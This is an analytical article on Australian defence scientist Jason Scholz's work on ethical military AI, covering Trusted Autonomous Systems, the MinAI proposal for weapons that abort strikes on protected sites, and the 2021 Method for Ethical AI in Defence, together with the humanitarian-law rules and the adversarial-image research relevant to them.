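# Jason Scholz on the Ethical Assurance of Military Autonomous Systems

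## Jason Scholz's career and the legal terms his work relies on

Jason Scholz is an Australian defence scientist who has written, mostly with co-authors, about keeping military robots and artificial intelligence (AI) within legal and ethical limits. He and the ethicist Jai Galliott argued that weapons should carry simple AI that stops them from striking protected people and places, and that a ban on AI in weapons would prevent this. He also co-wrote *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), which offers defence projects tools for managing ethical risk. Much of the dispute around this work concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. For some of the time he was writing on this subject, Scholz ran a government-funded company that developed military autonomous systems, so he had a stake in the outcome of that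 dispute.

### Decision research and Trusted Autonomous Systems

Scholz's research background is in decision-making. At the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG, also written DST Group), the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, he led work on cognitive psychology, software that advises people or decides for them, and ways of combining human and machine decisions. This comes from the guest notes to *The Future of Military Technology*, an episode of the podcast *Law and the Future of War*. By the time of the episode, he had over fifty refereed publications and several patents, in fields from telecommunications and signal processing to AI.

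He was also a tenured Innovation Professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, and in 2021 he won the McNeil Prize, which goes to someone in Australian industry for an outstanding contribution to the navy's capabilities. The defence writer Robbin Laird mentions both in *The Eco-System for Next Generation Autonomous Systems and Shaping a Way Ahead* (2021). It covers a talk Scholz gave in April 2021 to the Williams Foundation, an Australian defence think tank, and an interview he gave the following month.

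Scholz ran Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), the first of Australia's Defence Cooperative Research Centres. Through these centres, the Department of Defence pays companies and universities to work together on technology it wants. The government announced TAS in July 2017, and it started in mid-2018 as a not-for-profit company with its own board. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*, the founding members were BAE Systems Australia, the manufacturer DefendTex, RMIT University and the Department of Defence.

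The core funding came from a single Defence grant. The Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020) lists a term of 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024 and a value of A$55 million including tax, corrected from A$50 million. The Queensland government and the armed services paid for further work. Companies had a good deal to gain because, under the rules in DST Group's *Defence CRC*, the industry partner generally owned any intellectual property a project produced, while Defence kept a free licence to use it for research.

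In his slides for the Williams Foundation talk, *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, Scholz counted 14 projects and more than A$250 million in total commitments, which presumably include partners' pledges as well as public money. He also reported a successful external review led by Ian Chubb, a former Australian chief scientist. The review was not entirely independent, because Chubb had sat on the expert panel that helped plan the centre.

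Much of the technology TAS funded does not fire weapons. One project, which Thales led from 2020 with total investment of over A$14 million, produced a prototype team of robotic craft for clearing sea mines. Others worked on high-altitude balloons, ground vehicles for electronic warfare and software for allocating radio spectrum. Athena AI, developed by two small firms, Skyborne Technologies and Cyborg Dynamics, is closer to targeting. It recognises objects in camera images and presents the results to a human decision-maker. TAS also ran two "common good" activities, one on ethics and law and the other on assurance. With support from Advance Queensland, a state government programme, it built the RAS-Gateway, an online guide to help businesses follow the rules on autonomous systems.

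Still, the centre existed to arm and equip the Australian Defence Force (ADF). Scholz gave its purpose as "asymmetric advantage so the ADF can fight and win", and every project had to have the potential to greatly change how the ADF fights. Someone in that job has an obvious incentive to conclude that military autonomy can be made ethical. The conclusion might still be right, but it needs support from people who don't share that incentive.

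Scholz was still chief executive in May 2021, and by about 2024 Glen Schafer held the post. It is unclear when Scholz left or what posts he has held since. In an admiring profile by Defence Connect, an Australian defence news outlet, Schafer described the centre's toolkits and codes of practice as part of its "legacy". The number of projects had by then reached 23.

TAS's fate is only a little clearer. Its grant's recorded term ended in June 2024, though the scheme allowed a centre one extension of up to three years. The company dropped "Defence CRC" from its name at some point, and Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)* lists it under the new name. In August 2026 the federal government set up another body that brings Defence, industry and universities together. Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026) describes it as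 the nation's first Defence Research Centre. It is unclear whether the new body has taken over any of TAS's work.

### What Scholz means by autonomy and trust

Scholz edited *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018) with Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales and Darryn Reid of DSTG, and the three wrote its opening chapter. They begin their account of autonomy with an agent that acts in an environment and survives what the environment does to it. Action has three parts: intent (what the agent is trying to bring about), awareness (what it believes the world is like) and capability (what it can do to change the world). The agent compares awareness with intent and picks the capability that should reduce the difference. For example, if a drone ordered to watch a bridge sees only river, it turns until the bridge comes into view.

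A thermostat does something very similar, and few people would call it autonomous. Abbass and colleagues answer this objection later in the chapter by tying autonomy to uncertainty. In a predictable setting, they say, ordinary automation is enough.

The survival requirement is harder to apply. They write that an agent whose first action destroys it would not demonstrate autonomy. A missile that searches an area, picks a tank and blows itself up might still meet the requirement, because each turn of the search could count as an earlier action. It would be an autonomous weapon system either way, because that definition depends only on who or what selects and attacks the target. The two definitions serve different purposes, so evidence that a machine is autonomous in the engineers' sense does not show whether it falls under a proposed ban.

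King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) treats autonomy as a matter of degree rather than something a machine either has or lacks. Abbass, Scholz and Reid cite a 2012 recommendation by the US Defense Science Board to abandon "levels of autonomy" and look at how people and systems work together. They borrow a model of personal development from popular psychology, in which a machine should progress from dependence through independence to interdependence, and fall back on independence if it loses contact with the rest of its team. TAS had a more cautious rule for the systems it wanted to build. As Laird quotes it, a machine in trouble asks a human for help and goes into a safe mode if none comes. A weapon that loses its radio link might therefore keep operating on its own under the first approach but shift to a safe mode under the second.

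Speaking for himself in 2021, Scholz described how humans and machines would work together but did not define terms. Humans give machines a goal, the machines reply with what they can do to reach it, and "a contract agreement is formed". The machines then subcontract parts of the job to other machines, within the commander's intent, and adapt as the battle changes. His slides include sample orders such as "I authorise immediate fire on that surface target", so a human still authorises the shot in at least some of these exchanges. It is less clear how much that human would know about the subcontracted machines. The attraction is that one person can direct many vehicles. Scholz told Laird that in a 2018 naval exercise, a single operator at a workstation controlled 13 semi-autonomous vehicles at once, in the air, on land, and on and under the water.

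The 2018 chapter does not define trust, and Abbass and colleagues doubt that researchers will ever agree on a definition. They insist that trust must be mutual, so the machine also needs some means of judging the human. They also anticipate Scholz's later work with Galliott by calling a machine's ability to refuse a goal "an important trust requirement" where the machine is aware that a critical condition, such as the legality of the action, does not hold.

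Scholz also wrote one chapter of the book alone, on shaping the errors of an image classifier. Every classifier makes mistakes, but some do more harm than others. Mistaking a hospital for a barracks kills patients, which is worse than losing a target by mistaking a barracks for a hospital. Scholz gave some categories more weight than others during training, which shifted a neural network's errors between categories. This gives users reason to be confident about the categories they care most about, but an opponent who can tamper with the weights can also shift the errors to where they do the most harm.

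### The law that governs an attack

Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building that intelligence officers have marked as an enemy command post. An aircraft releases a guided bomb. As it falls, its camera picks up a red cross on the roof, and the building turns out to be a hospital. A human chose the target, so the bomb is not an autonomous weapon system. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, still applies to the strike.

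Its basic rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A protected object is any person, place or thing that the law forbids attacking, such as a hospital.

The commander has not necessarily committed a crime. A commander is judged on the information reasonably available at the time, and an honest, reasonable mistake about the target is not a war crime. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which Australia is a party, requires attackers to do everything feasible to check what they are attacking, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The difficulty in this case is the word "apparent", because the red cross is visible in the bomb's camera picture, but if nobody is watching that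 picture, no human knows that the attack should stop. Galliott and Scholz's MinAI, a proposal for AI that can only call off a strike, addresses that gap.

A hospital marked with a red cross can still lose its protection. If troops fire from its windows, the other side may attack it, but only after giving a warning, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and only if the warning is ignored. The hospital's protection therefore depends on how people are using the building, which is much harder to detect with a camera than the emblem is.

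Proportionality applies to lawful targets. Suppose the building really was a command post, with a clinic next door. The commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects against the "concrete and direct" military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. No formula exists for this, and two competent officers can reach different conclusions from the same facts. This makes proportionality much harder to put into software than the recognition of a painted symbol.

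The law also forbids making a soldier the object of attack once that soldier clearly shows an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. If the defenders of the command post walk out under a white flag halfway through the bomb's flight, they gain this protection, though the building may still be a lawful target.

People may be tempted to fake this kind of protection. Perfidy is the war crime of feigning protected status, for example under a false red cross, to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Soldiers commit perfidy if they raise a white flag and then shoot the troops who come to accept their surrender. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition store only to prevent bombing breaks a separate rule against misuse of the emblem. The distinction matters for any weapon that avoids targets marked with a red cross, because an enemy could defeat it just by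 painting one on a roof.

All of these rules apply to a particular attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. It carries out this Article 36 review itself and need not publish the result. Reviewers of the guided bomb would ask, among other things, whether a crew can aim it at one building and expect to hit that building. Their review would not cover a decision, years later, to put a hospital on the target list.

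The review also covers modified weapons, which makes software updates a problem. Scholz told Laird that with small autonomous systems, "to add a new capability you just download it as software". If the download changes what a weapon can recognise or attack, lawyers have to review it as a new weapon, possibly several times a year. Scholz listed Article 36 reviews among TAS's legal work, and a Queensland Government summary lists the consultancy International Weapons Review as a TAS participant.

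### Assurance, and what "ethical" adds to it

In engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim, and also the work of producing evidence for those claims. A maker might claim that nine out of ten guided bombs land within five metres of the aim point. The evidence would be test drops, analysis of what happens when an enemy jams the satellite signal, and records that let an outsider check both.

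"Assurance" has a looser meaning in research on how people relate to machines. The survey *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017) treats assurances as things that affect how much a user trusts a machine and therefore how the user behaves towards it. Such an assurance could influence the user even if it were unjustified. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research organisation that advises the Pentagon, prefers the stricter sense and equates assurance with "justified objective trust". It urges engineers to stop talking about "building in trust" and to use existing testing and evaluation methods.

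Scholz used the phrase "building trust" to introduce TAS's common-good work in 2021. The disagreement is partly about wording, since under that phrase he listed accreditation, new standards, and verification and validation, which are the sort of thing IDA is asking for. His remarks to Laird are harder to reconcile with IDA's requests. He said that cheap systems that a force might use only once or a few times will not need thirty years of systems engineering documentation, and that engineers can redesign and test them quickly in simulation. That is sensible for a balloon that costs a few thousand dollars, but an outsider assessing anything that carries a warhead would have to rely heavily on the documentation.

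Ethical assurance means producing evidence, from design to use, that a system's ethical and legal risks have been identified and managed. This is much broader than the claim about five metres. A bomb that lands exactly on its aim point passes the engineering test even if the aim point is a hospital. To assess the risk of striking a hospital, an assessor also has to examine how the target list was compiled, what the operator's screen showed and who had the authority to call off the strike.

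Some of that evidence can still be numerical. A laboratory can show a classifier a thousand pictures of marked hospitals, some with snow or smoke over the roof, and count the ones it misses. Proportionality can't be tested this way because there is no agreed right answer to score against. An assessor can usually show only that a qualified person had the relevant facts, made the judgement and recorded the reasons. Meeting every requirement of that kind does not ensure that the weapon will avoid hitting a hospital.

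## Weapons that refuse to strike protected people and places, 2018 to 2020

Paperwork done before a strike cannot catch a mistake that becomes visible only during it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed a last check inside the weapon to prevent incidents such as a missile hitting a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. They asked why weapons that already carry advanced seekers, the sensors that guide them to a target, could not also recognise a red cross and abort the strike. Scholz was then chief scientist of TAS and also worked for DSTG.

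### How MinAI works

Galliott and Scholz call their proposal minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People choose the target through the ordinary military process and give the weapon its target data, so the software never selects a target. It searches the area the strike would affect for unexpected protected objects, such as a marked hospital, or behaviour, such as surrender. The strike goes ahead unless the software finds one of these, in which case the weapon overrides the order, switches to a fail-safe instruction and logs the event for people to review later.

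MinAI can catch only unexpected emblems, meaning those the targeting team failed to notice. If the team knows about a red cross on a roof and has concluded that the enemy painted it there to protect an ammunition store, the weapon ignores the emblem, because Galliott and Scholz leave that judgement to humans. If the team is wrong and the building is a hospital, the weapon still hits it.

Galliott and Scholz do not say what the fail-safe instruction should be. A drone can keep its missile and fly home, but a bomb already released has to land somewhere. A planner would need to pick a safe place for it before each attack, and a dense city may not have one.

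Galliott and Scholz admit that some of the things MinAI should detect are much harder to detect than others. Checking the aim point against a stored list of hospitals, schools and religious sites takes little more than a database and accurate navigation. Recognising a painted emblem is a fairly standard computer vision task. Recognising that a wounded soldier has stopped fighting, or that someone with raised arms is surrendering, is much harder. Their list also includes surrender beacons, which would make it easier to detect the surrender of anyone who has one.

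Galliott and Scholz's train example doesn't fit this scheme very well. The bridge may be a lawful target, so whether the attack may go ahead depends on proportionality. If the weapon aborted whenever unexpected civilians came into view, it would be stricter than the law. If it instead weighed the passengers against the bridge, it would be doing the kind of reasoning that they want to keep out of MinAI.

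### The ethical governor and MaxAI

That weighing belongs to what they call maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, which reasons about everything that is ethically permitted, forbidden or required in an attack. Their example is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". Arkin writes about machines with lethal autonomy, by which he means that they can attack without a human initiating or confirming either the choice of target or the order to fire.

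In Arkin's design, the robot's control software proposes an attack and the governor checks it. The governor first compares the situation with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire), and blocks the attack if it would break one. It then looks for a standing order that requires the attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the attack if it finds none. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that should destroy the target with little harm to bystanders. If the remaining harm is too great for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

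Arkin's team tested this in simulation. In one mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited strikes near cultural landmarks, which included the cemetery. MinAI with a list of protected sites could have done much the same. In another mission, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It used a table of how much collateral damage was acceptable given the target's military importance. The team had made up the table's values for the demonstration, so someone would still have to supply real ones.

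Galliott and Scholz object that this kind of reasoning is prone to error, particularly where interests conflict. MaxAI could also introduce a fatal mistake, whereas MinAI can only stop a strike that a human has already ordered. They therefore describe MaxAI as supererogatory, meaning that it may be good to do but nobody has a duty to do it. They add that it might even be unethical, while they claim a "moral imperative" for MinAI.

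Their argument for that imperative is weaker. They say that developing MinAI is "ethically justified" as a way to meet obligations to humanity, but an action can be justified without being a duty. The legal duty to take every feasible step to check a target could support the imperative, because once a cheap and reliable detector exists, leaving it out is hard to defend. But Galliott and Scholz give no test results or costs to show that such a detector exists.

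### What false alarms cost

An invented example shows roughly how reliable the detector would have to be. Suppose commanders approve 1,000 strikes, and 5 of them would hit a protected object that nobody expected. The detector recognises 90% of those objects (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other strikes, all of which are lawful. On average, the results would be as follows.

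| | Weapon aborts | Weapon strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected protected object (5 strikes) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| No such object (995 strikes) | 19.9 | 975.1 |

The weapon stops 4 or 5 of the bad strikes but also aborts about 20 lawful ones. Although the detector sounds accurate, fewer than one in five aborts is correct because protected objects are so rare among approved targets.

MinAI could still be worth using here if preventing one wrong strike matters more than losing four or five lawful ones. A crew can often go back to bomb a warehouse the next day, but aborting a strike on a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town may itself lead to civilian deaths. Commanders who see more than four wrong aborts for every right one may also switch the detector off.

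The fixed percentages are a simplification. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues for assessing a system's reliability at a particular task with a particular user. A 90% score on clean roofs in daylight would be weak evidence of how well the system would perform with surrendering soldiers at night.

### Blinding or deceiving the weapon

An enemy who knows that a weapon carries MinAI may try to defeat it, for example by damaging the sensor. Galliott and Scholz reply that a target that does this in self-defence is not behaving as a humanitarian object would, so MinAI is not needed in that case.

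This works for an isolated target, such as a warship that dazzles a missile's seeker with a laser. It fails when a hospital stands beside a defended target. The crew of an anti-aircraft gun may blind a bomb aimed at the gun, but that hostile act is evidence only about the crew. The hospital's staff have done nothing, so the hospital is still protected. Jamming satellite navigation over the district could also make the check against stored hospital locations unreliable.

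Galliott and Scholz separately address the possibility that someone could disable MinAI to cause a humanitarian disaster. They say this would be a crime, and that it could happen only if somebody had already neglected the target's legal status, which should be the main concern. But MinAI is meant to catch that kind of neglect.

A designer has to decide what the weapon does when its sensors are blinded. If it continues the strike, it is no worse than the same weapon without MinAI, and this is probably the best defence of the proposal. If it aborts, the hospital is safer, but an enemy with a suitable laser can stop every strike. Galliott and Scholz's description implies that the weapon continues, since it aborts only when it detects something protected.

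The enemy can also display a false red cross. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy, though it will often be only misuse of the emblem. They reply that attackers can cross-check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the emblem is distinctive enough for wide-area surveillance to detect. The targeting team can then treat the false emblem as expected. This works for a depot that stays in place for weeks, but it does little when soldiers unroll a red cross over a truck ten minutes before the strike. The weapon then aborts, and the enemy gains time.

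### The stop-sign experiments

A subtler threat is adversarial images, which are patterns an attacker computes to make a neural network misidentify what is in front of it. Galliott and Scholz consider a red cross that a seeker recognises but people can't see, and markings that look like weathering but hide a real red cross from the software. They compare two studies of stop signs, which they regard as similar to the red cross emblem.

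In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) searched for a pattern that would make a classifier misread a sign from many distances and angles. They confined the pattern to patches that resemble graffiti and stuck it on a real stop sign in black and white. The classifier, which labels a picture already cropped to the sign, misread the sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

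Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same team's pictures and videos. A detector has to find the sign in a whole scene before labelling it. Both detectors found every altered sign in the still images, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues suggested that detectors draw imprecise boxes around objects, which may disrupt the pattern.

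Galliott and Scholz took the second study as an answer to the first and misreported it as showing that the original team had confused detectors with classifiers. Lu and colleagues noted that the original team had not intended to attack a detector, and they expressly declined to claim that detectors were immune.

The reassurance was also out of date by the time Galliott and Scholz's article appeared in winter 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, had already hidden stop signs from YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor video frames with a printed poster and in 63.5% with stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, which it was not designed to fool, in 40.2% of outdoor frames. In preliminary tests, they also made a detector report stop signs that did not exist. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes another successful attack on Faster R-CNN, although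 a person would probably notice the changes to the sign.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale tests of such attacks on commercial products. Known attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after detecting it. A MinAI weapon could do the same and abort after detecting a red cross only once. This would make the emblem harder to hide but cause more false alarms.

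These experiments used road signs at close range, so their percentages do not apply to an emblem seen from the air. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down is easier than computing an adversarial pattern. Similarly, an enemy who wants a hospital bombed may not need such techniques, and could instead cover the emblem on its roof with a tarpaulin.

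Galliott and Scholz want open access to MinAI's code and training images, so that people everywhere can test and strengthen it and poorer countries can afford it. They also suggest sharing technical data through Article 36 reviews. Open access would give attackers the same files, but secrecy might not help much, since the poster designed for YOLO also worked on a different detector.

### The 2018 doubts about more capable AI

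Galliott and Scholz anticipated that some readers might prefer to wait for better AI and build MaxAI instead. They treated artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, as speculation, and pointed to failures such as Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot the company withdrew after it began producing racist and sexual messages. Neural networks could beat champions at Go and poker, they said, but could not match human reasoning in open environments such as roads and war zones. They also doubted that powerful enough computers would fit into a disposable weapon at an acceptable cost.

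AI's capabilities have advanced much faster than they allowed for. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes large language models as part of military workflows in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. A seeker with better AI could in principle recognise far more than painted symbols. The doubt about hardware may still be partly justified, because a model that runs in a data centre will not necessarily run on a small bomb.

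Their worries about supervision have held up better. They expected people to have trouble questioning systems that can't explain their reasoning, to rely on them for difficult decisions and to lose some of their own moral skill. Küsters and Conradie find that human oversight often exists in name only, partly because the systems are opaque and partly because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias). That is a good reason to hesitate over MaxAI even if it works. It also applies to MinAI, because people may trust an emblem detector too much.

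### Who answers for a refusal

Galliott and Scholz say that the ethical agency built into MinAI is "less removed from the human moral agency" than in MaxAI. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, is more worried about the distance that any coded ethics creates. He argues that a weapon bound by its code is not a full moral agent, because it can't reflect on its rules and reject them, so a human has to answer for the harm it does. But programmers can't foresee every situation. If they use machine learning to fill the gaps, the weapon's choices move further from anything a person decided, while commanders and politicians remain fully responsible and could be punished for acts they couldn't control or reasonably predict.

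Both claims can be true, because Galliott and Scholz compare MinAI with a more complicated machine, while Bellaby asks how far any such machine is from a human decision. He objects to AI weapons in general, and his objection has little force against a MinAI strike that goes ahead, because a person chose the target and ordered the attack. It has more force when the weapon refuses to strike. For example, the weapon might mistake a pattern on a tarpaulin for a red cross and spare a rocket launcher, which then kills twenty people in a nearby town. In that case, the commander was right to order the strike, and no human decided to call it off.

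Galliott and Scholz might answer that the rule has a clear human source because programmers hard-coded it. The rule against striking a red cross can be hard-coded, but a neural network identifies a red cross in a blurred picture based on what it learned from its training images. This is the kind of gap that troubles Bellaby. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) suggests another reply, that technology was distancing people from the consequences of force long before AI. That makes the problem less new, but it doesn't establish who should answer to the families in the town.

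How much this matters depends on what someone wants from an ethical weapon. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, Enemark distinguishes people who focus on outcomes from those who focus on human moral agency. The first group may accept an occasional unexplained abort if fewer hospitals are hit. The second group should at least prefer MinAI to MaxAI, because under MinAI a human still makes every decision to attack.

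### The 2020 code and its two dangers

By July 2020 Scholz was chief executive of TAS. That month Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, added a 14-point code for MinAI. The publisher makes only the abstract and headings free to read. The headings give the subject of each point but not what it requires:

1. Purpose.
2. A positive balance of risks.
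3. Avoiding ethical dilemmas as far as possible.
4. "Mixed initiative agreements" for managing armed conflict.
5. The primacy of human life.
6. Military commanders' decisions to sacrifice specific lives.
7. Machines' role in minimising innocent casualties.
8. The accountability of commanders, developers and defence departments.
9. The security of ethical weapons.
10. Awareness and records of transfers of responsibility.
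11. Humans "on" and "off" the loop, meaning with or without a person supervising.
12. Machines that go on learning by themselves.
13. Fail-safe management.
14. Military education and training.

In computing, "mixed initiative" usually means that either the person or the software can take the lead, which resembles the agreements between humans and machines that Scholz described in 2021. The seventh point sounds broader than the 2018 proposal, because a machine that minimises casualties has to compare outcomes, and Galliott and Scholz had left that to MaxAI. The heading alone doesn't show whether they had changed their minds.

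They returned to the subject in the 2021 Oxford volume *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, this time with Scholz as first author. The chapter's title, "The Humanitarian Imperative For Minimally-Just AI In Weapons", is close to the subtitle of the 2018 article, which suggests that the chapter restates the article's argument. It appears in a part of the book called "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", which is odd because humans choose the proposed weapon's targets. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt later proposed 11 principles for military AI in *Taming the Killer Robot*, which Scholz did not co-write.

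The 2020 chapter also names two dangers of MinAI, one of which is complacency, together with the transfer of responsibility. In the invented example, if targeting teams came to rely on the weapon and checked less carefully, the number of bad strikes among 1,000 approvals might rise from 5 to 50. A detector with 90% sensitivity would miss 5 of those, so the weapon would hit as many protected objects as it would with careful checks and no detector.

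The other danger is that combatants are denied the technology for surrendering. An army might withhold beacons from its own soldiers to keep them fighting, and a poor militia might never have any. A weapon that recognised only beacons would strike soldiers who had clearly surrendered without one.

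## The method for ethical AI in Defence, from the 2019 workshop to its later use

MinAI would go inside a weapon, but Defence also wants AI for other uses, such as stock control, recruitment and intelligence analysis. In 2019 Defence lacked a common method for managing the ethical risks of these projects. TAS, DSTG and Plan Jericho, an innovation programme of the Royal Australian Air Force, tried to develop one at a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August that year. The workshop had 104 participants from 45 organisations.

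*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes the workshop and three tools that its organisers developed afterwards. Scholz is the third of the report's four authors. According to its cover, the report gives the views of workshop participants and is not an official position of Defence. When it released the report in February 2021, the Department of Defence (2021) said only that the report would support "the potential development" of policy.

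### How the workshop chose its topics

Participants sat at eight tables, most of which were assigned a use of AI, such as personnel management or "force application", which includes autonomous weapons. They entered hypotheses on an online platform called BetterBeliefs. A hypothesis was a simple proposition that a reasonable person could accept or reject, usually about what people ought to or may do. Other participants voted on it, attached evidence for or against it, and rated the evidence, which ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers. The organisers encouraged people to add ideas they did not believe.

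Only 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. To become a basis for the report, a hypothesis had to pass four thresholds:

- a weight of evidence above 7, on a score that rises with good supporting evidence and falls with refuting evidence
- a degree of belief above 0.8, meaning that more than 80% of voters agreed
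- more than 2 items of evidence
- more than 11 contributors.

These thresholds are not very demanding. The average hypothesis received 11.5 votes and 2.7 items of evidence. If "contributors" includes voters, a hypothesis could meet the belief and contributor thresholds with 12 voters, 10 of whom agreed.

About a dozen of the 45 organisations at the workshop were parts of Defence, and at least six others made military equipment. The International Committee of the Red Cross attended, but the attendance list includes no group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. A sample like this can show which concerns occur to well-informed people who mostly work in or near defence, but not how widely others share them, and no vote can establish that a moral claim is true.

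In the scoring, refuting evidence cancels supporting evidence, so a contentious hypothesis scores close to zero and drops out. "AI systems should be safe" would pass easily, but a claim about whether machines may ever choose whom to attack would probably fail, however much evidence people brought to it. Devitt and colleagues call the data patchy and recommend further workshops. They also consulted DSTG, the ADF and TAS when shaping the final topics, so it is hard to tell how far any one topic reflects the votes.

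Kate Devitt, the lead author, had helped design the platform and was chief executive of the company licensed to use it. She told participants about this interest, her employer approved the arrangement, and the organisers used the platform free of charge. That is proper disclosure, but repeating the exercise with a different platform and organisers would be more convincing.

### The five facets

Devitt and colleagues grouped 20 topics under five "facets", each with a question for project teams to answer.

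| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command, education |
| Governance | How do people control it? | Human factors, transparency, confidence, resilience, scope, effectiveness, integration |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Safety, testing and evaluation, misuse and other risks, supply chain, sovereign capability (not depending on foreign suppliers), data subjects (people whose data the AI uses), authority pathway (help with decisions to attack) |
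| Law | How can people use it lawfully? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability, explainability |

The law facet is the most distinctive. Devitt and colleagues found no equivalent in the Australian government's civilian AI principles or those drafted for the US Department of Defense. Participants suggested that AI could recognise protected symbols, and the report cites mistaken attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen as an example. Those hospitals were already on no-strike lists, so a simple check against stored locations might have helped.

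The report also says that MinAI "could be used today in all forms of existing conventional weapons", citing a 2018 conference paper by Scholz and Galliott. Scholz co-wrote both documents, so the citation gives the claim no independent support.

Two of the topics need more explanation. The first is confidence. Participants considered whether an AI system that gives advice should also state how confident it is. Many image classifiers already produce a number that looks like confidence, using the softmax function. If the network gives class *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, softmax turns it into a share of the total:

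*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

Suppose a classifier trained only to recognise trucks, tanks and ambulances is given an image of a school bus. If its raw scores for the three classes are 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives "truck" a share of 94%. The shares must add up to 100%, so the output cannot show that the object is none of the three. Devitt and colleagues therefore want a separate measure of whether the model has learned the right class at all. One way to estimate this is to run the network many times with random parts switched off and see how much its outputs vary.

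Even with a good measure, the operator must still decide what to do about a figure like 65%. Devitt and colleagues cite research that divides human analysts' confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much new information would change the answer. The last could matter a great deal in practice. A second pass by the drone may settle the question if the 65% comes from a blurred picture, so the operator should wait if possible, but another pass may add nothing if the picture is sharp and the object is ambiguous. Devitt and colleagues leave open how to show all this without overloading people.

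The other topic is trust, which Devitt and colleagues divide into competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). People can trust one without the other, as when a driver relies on Google Maps for directions but distrusts what Google does with the data. In their view, machines have no integrity of their own, so this part of trust depends on the people and organisations behind them.

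The model is useful for showing what testing leaves out. Test drops provide evidence of a guided bomb's competence, but little evidence of whether its maker would report a fault if doing so could lose the company a contract. The model's weakness is that it mainly explains why people trust things. An operator may sincerely believe in a company's good character and be wrong, and the model offers no way to check.

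### The checklist, the risk matrix and the LEAPP

The simplest of the three tools is a checklist with six parts:

1. Describe the military context in which people will use the AI.
2. Explain the types of decision it supports.
3. Explain how it works with human operators, and how the project will guard against misuse.
4. Explain which frameworks the project will use.
5. Employ subject-matter experts to guide development.
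6. Employ suitable verification and validation techniques.

The checklist would make a team think about operators and misuse before it writes much software. But it sets no standard of performance, so a team could answer every item truthfully about a system that fails to recognise half the hospitals in its view.

The risk matrix is more specific. It has a row for each project activity and eight columns. An invented row for software that warns operators about protected sites might look like this, turned on its side:

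| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Test recognition of marked hospitals |
| Ethical issue | Software misses a red cross on a damaged or smoke-covered roof (law facet, protected symbols) |
| Risk | High |
| Actions | Test on 500 aerial pictures of marked roofs, including 200 with damage or smoke; retrain if it misses more than 5% in any condition |
| Timeline | First and second quarters, before any trial with troops |
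| Outcome | Miss rate for each condition, given to the officer running the trial |
| Assignee | The project's test manager, by name |
| Status | 50% complete; smoke not yet tested |

The row turns a vague concern into a task with a deadline. The 5% limit makes the task effective, but the method gives no guidance on choosing that number. The matrix is closer to a to-do list with a risk rating than to a conventional risk matrix, which would also set the likelihood of a harm against its severity.

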